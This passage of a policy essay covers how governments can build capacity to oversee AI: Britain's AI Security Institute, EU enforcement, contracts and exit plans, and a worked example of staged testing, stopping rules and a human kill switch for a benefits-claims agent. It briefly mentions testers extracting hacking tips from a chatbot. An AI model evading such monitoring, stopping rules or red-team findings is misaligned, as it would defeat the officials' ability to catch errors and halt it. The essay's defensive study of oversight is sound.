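|---|---|---|
| States could buy technology faster than they could train people to judge it | Carries over | About the same |
| Inspectors needed money and authority as well as knowledge | Carries over | About the same |
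| Buyers depended on foreign suppliers | Carries over for countries that rent foreign models, but weakens for powerful states with their own suppliers | Lower for powerful states |
| A bad purchase lasted for decades | Weakens, because governments can replace models sooner | Lower, if they keep testing |
| Foreign engineers could pass on what they knew | Weakens, because developers don't fully understand their own models | Higher |
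| Technology could not help to inspect itself | Weakens, because AI can write proofs and review records | Lower if people check its work, higher if it replaces them |
| Debt and invasion cost states control of their revenue | Fails for powerful states, and has no close equivalent elsewhere | Lower for the state, but not for the people it makes decisions about |
| Weapons did nothing on their own | Fails for AI agents | Higher |
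| A state had years to master one generation of technology | Fails for knowledge of particular models, but not for general skills | Higher |

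## How could a government build oversight capacity while it adopts AI?

A government can build much of its oversight capacity while it uses AI, if it starts where mistakes do little harm. But before the system makes any decisions, the government needs test cases with known answers, a way to record what the system does, an official who can stop it, and staff who can take over its work. These are hard to add once a ministry depends on the system.

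### Britain's team of testers

Britain has one of the largest government teams for testing AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and by 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. The institute says it receives £66 million a year and priority use of government supercomputers. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

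Staff at the institute below the most senior posts can earn up to £145,000 a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". If 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their pay would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the yearly budget, which also has to cover policy staff, research grants and the tests themselves. Testing on a small budget can mislead, because a model given little computing power may seem less dangerous than it is. The institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

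The institute's testers try to make models do dangerous things and report the weaknesses they find to the developer, which tries to fix them. In the spring of 2026 they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to DSIT, the science and technology department that runs it, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, but keeps much of its research private.

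Having these experts inside government has also helped their warnings reach ministers. In November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

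However, the institute can't require anyone to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge it highly effective but point out that its access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute says its partnerships give it privileged access to how companies develop AI, but The Star reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a legal right of access to models among ten gaps in British policy. Goodwill may be enough while companies find the testing useful, but it is least dependable when a company has a serious problem to hide.

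The European Union began with legal powers. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers must document their models, and they have further duties if their models pose systemic risks. The European Commission oversees these rules through its AI Office, and can demand information from a developer, evaluate its model and fine it. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that enforcement is divided between the Office, the wider Commission and national authorities, so it depends on coordination and adequate staff and resources. The British approach can produce test results sooner, but only the European one can compel an unwilling company to cooperate, and this helps only if officials can judge what the company hands over.

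Neither body can replace the tests a ministry runs on its own claims, and nor can the US testing centre. In a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan said the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them.

### Keeping what temporary experts know

Outside experts can get a ministry started quickly, but they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Meiji Japan dealt with this by training successors while its foreign engineers were still there. A ministry could similarly hire an AI engineer for two years and pair the engineer with a permanent official. They would design the first tests together, and by the second year the official would run them alone.

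Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a study of 27 former US chief AI officers, finds that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This suggests that an expert from industry will probably go back to it. Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, left in July 2026 to return to Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). A ministry should plan for such departures, and may keep more expertise by training people who already have careers in public service. Career histories don't measure how much knowledge an agency loses when someone leaves, however, because that depends on whether someone else can run the tests and find the records.

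Permanent posts are not always secure either. About a quarter of the US government's AI-specific job advertisements appeared from 2024 onward, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. When mass dismissals began in February 2025, many new recruits were still on probation and easier to remove. Pairing outside experts with established officials offers some protection against this.

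Experts from industry may also have a financial interest in what they test. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who co-founded the British institute, sold his stake after joining. A ministry could make selling such stakes a condition of the job.

### Contracts, exit plans and shared tests

A ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can insist on complete logs, the right to test each version, notice of updates, and continued use of the old version while it tests the new one. It should also secure the right to share its findings with other public bodies, which the US disaster agency FEMA failed to do.

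A contract can't protect the ministry from an order by the supplier's government, and such an order may leave no time to prepare. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, it gave the company less than 90 minutes, according to a member in a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026. An exit plan therefore has to work without the supplier's help. The ministry needs its own copy of its data and instructions, a second model that has passed the same tests, and enough people to decide urgent claims by hand.

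Small states can share some of the testing. Suppose a thorough test of one new model's hacking abilities costs £500,000, and 12 models need testing each year. Twelve states working separately would each spend £6 million a year. If each tested one model and shared the results, each would spend £500,000. They might also get better access to models by negotiating together.

Some of the groundwork exists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in 10 other countries, and Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other governments, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But a state that relied entirely on British results would depend on Britain's access to the models. Each state should repeat a few of the shared tests to check the results and keep its testers in practice. It would also need to test the models in its own languages.

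### Why approval at the start is not enough

Many public bodies already have offices that check new technology, but these may be poorly suited to AI agents. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) reports interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. It also uses earlier research to identify five tasks that an agency takes on with an AI agent. The agency has to test the agent, monitor it, divide responsibility among the offices whose data and tools it uses, protect it from attack, and arrange independent audits of all this.

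The officials described separate offices for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some with the power to veto a project. These offices usually became involved only at certain points, such as when a project began or started using a new kind of data. Oversight generally wasn't continuous after approval. This arrangement suits software that rarely changes, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps a day, and a separate office can't approve each one.

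Project teams often saw the compliance offices as adversaries, and some reduced the scope of their projects before those offices saw them. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI specifically. Staff outside the digital units had little time or technical training for extra checks. Agents also use data from several departments, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a mistake.

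Projects went better where compliance experts joined the team that ran them. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want the staff who work with an AI agent to do much of the daily oversight, with tools that use the terms of their job, while a central office coordinates. They would keep some central checks because an agent may influence the judgement of the people who work with it every day.

Six interviews can reveal problems but are too few to show how common they are, and all six officials came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. They mostly described the oversight of ordinary digital projects, so the conclusion that agents will make these problems worse is partly a prediction. It is plausible because agents act more often, which leaves less time to consult another office.

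### The case for adopting first

If a ministry delays adopting AI for two years while it assembles a perfect oversight team, people with valid claims may wait longer for money than they need to. Attackers won't delay their own use of AI in the meantime. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's benefits ministry offline. Burnham said AI seemed to have helped the attackers, though investigations were continuing. A government that has never used AI may be slow to recognize what its opponents can do with it.

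Testers also learn from real use, because they can't think up every kind of confusingly completed form or missing payslip themselves. A team that trains for two years before using a model will have studied outdated ones. Similarly, several states in Ralston's history of military borrowing built schools and tax offices because their new armies needed them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a broader reason to adopt early. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he draws on his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* to argue that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries and needs further inventions in each of them. For example, factories had to reorganize before they gained much from electricity. Ding argues that the United States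 rose between 1870 and 1914 because it adapted machine tools to almost every branch of industry, not because it dominated new sectors such as chemicals and electricity.

He applied this to China, which he thought was much better at producing AI than at spreading it. Some of his figures were already old when he wrote, such as those comparing American and Chinese companies' use of cloud computing in 2018. AI use has grown so much since 2024 that the essay is a poor guide to where China stands now, but the historical argument doesn't depend on those figures.

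Ding's argument is a good reason for governments to care about adoption, but not to put off oversight. He is explaining economic growth over decades, which a six-month trial at one ministry would hardly affect. He also lists a shortage of skilled people among the obstacles to adoption, and cites a Chinese report that companies couldn't verify and compare the effects of different models. Good testers would help with both problems. The British parliamentary committee also wants AI to spread through the economy, but thinks this won't happen unless people trust it.

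### What has to come first?

Some kinds of capacity can grow while a ministry uses AI, as reviewers learn where the system makes mistakes and officials get better at comparing suppliers. At Yokosuka, Japanese officials controlled the spending years before they could judge a ship's design.

The ministry has to do other things first because it can't easily do them later. Caseworkers should work out the correct answers to test claims before they see the system's answers, which might influence them. The system has to keep logs from the start because nobody can reconstruct them afterward. Once the ministry depends on the supplier, the supplier has less reason to accept new contract terms, and caseworkers who have left may not come back. The ministry also needs to know that the scheme is lawful, since even an accurate calculation can produce an unlawful debt.

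How much oversight a government needs before relying on an AI system also depends on whether officials can undo the system's mistakes. An official can correct a bad summary in minutes and pay a wrongly refused claim within weeks, although the claimant may have lost a home by then. Nobody can reverse a missile strike. An AI office assistant can therefore start with light checks, while a targeting system needs nearly all of its oversight in place before anyone relies on it.

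### A ministry with 300 caseworkers

A hypothetical ministry has 300 caseworkers, who together decide 2,000 disability claims a day and spend about an hour on each. It wants an AI agent to request missing documents, check claims against tax records and approve payments. The agent may not refuse claims, so it passes any it can't approve to a caseworker. The ministry will accept mistakes in at most 1 percent of the agent's decisions, the same rate as its caseworkers.

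The government sets up an oversight team of eight: two outside engineers on two-year contracts, two permanent officials paired with them, two statisticians, a security specialist, and an investigator who reports to someone outside the project. The team meets weekly with the data protection officer and several caseworkers so the compliance checks continue after approval.

To prepare the first test, two caseworkers independently decide each of 2,000 old claims. This takes 4,000 hours, or nearly six weeks for 20 people. The agent then has to pass three stages before wider use.

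| Stage | What the agent does | Who checks it | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old claims | Decides 2,000 claims with known answers | The oversight team | At most 12 mistakes |
| Trial, 8 weeks | Drafts decisions on 200 new claims a day | Caseworkers, who decide the same claims without seeing the drafts | At most 64 mistakes in 8,000 |
| Limited use, 12 weeks | Approves 200 claims a day | Caseworkers, who check every approval before payment | At most 100 mistakes in 12,000 |
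| Wider use | Approves 1,000 claims a day | Caseworkers, who check a random 100 a day | None, but the stopping rules apply |

An agent with a 1 percent error rate would make about 20 mistakes on the old claims. The limit is 12, so it would pass only about 4 percent of the time. An agent with a 0.5 percent error rate would pass about 79 percent of the time. The later limits are similarly strict. The whole process takes about six months, but staff start learning from the agent on new claims around the seventh week.

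Xavier recommends "if-then" rules that officials set in advance, so that an agency automatically tightens its controls or suspends a system when a warning sign appears. He hasn't tested his framework in practice, but such rules should make it harder for a ministry under pressure to explain away bad results.

In wider use, two caseworkers can check the 100 random approvals a day, at five minutes each. If the agent is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, they will find two or three mistakes in a week's 500 approvals. The ministry suspends the agent if they find:

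- 7 or more mistakes in a week, or
- 16 or more in four weeks.

If the error rate jumped to 2 percent, the weekly rule would catch it in the first week about 87 percent of the time. The rule would cause a false alarm only about once in 70 weeks. But if the rate rose only to 1 percent, the weekly rule would catch it in any given week only about 24 percent of the time. The four-week rule would catch that smaller rise about 84 percent of the time, but it would cause a false alarm in about one four-week period in 20.

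These figures are accurate only if reviewers recognize every mistake. To test whether they do, the team adds ten approvals that it knows are wrong to their pile each week and leaves those ten out of the count. If reviewers miss more than two, the team looks at how they are working.

The agent stops immediately, whatever its error rate, if it opens a record it has no permission to use, if its logs have gaps, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. The official on duty can switch it off without asking the people who run the project.

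That official also needs to know that claimants will still get their money. The agent approves 1,000 claims a day. Before allowing for holidays and illness, the ministry needs 143 caseworkers to handle the other 1,000 and two to review the agent's approvals. It could cut 155 of its 300 posts, but it cuts 80 and keeps 220 caseworkers.

If the ministry has to switch the agent off for two weeks, those 220 caseworkers can decide 1,540 claims a day, and a backlog of 4,600 builds up. Once the agent is running again, the 75 extra caseworkers can clear that backlog in about nine working days. At other times they can handle appeals and prepare new test claims. Keeping them and paying the oversight team reduces the saving from 155 posts to 72. If a second model later passes the same tests, the ministry may need fewer than 75.
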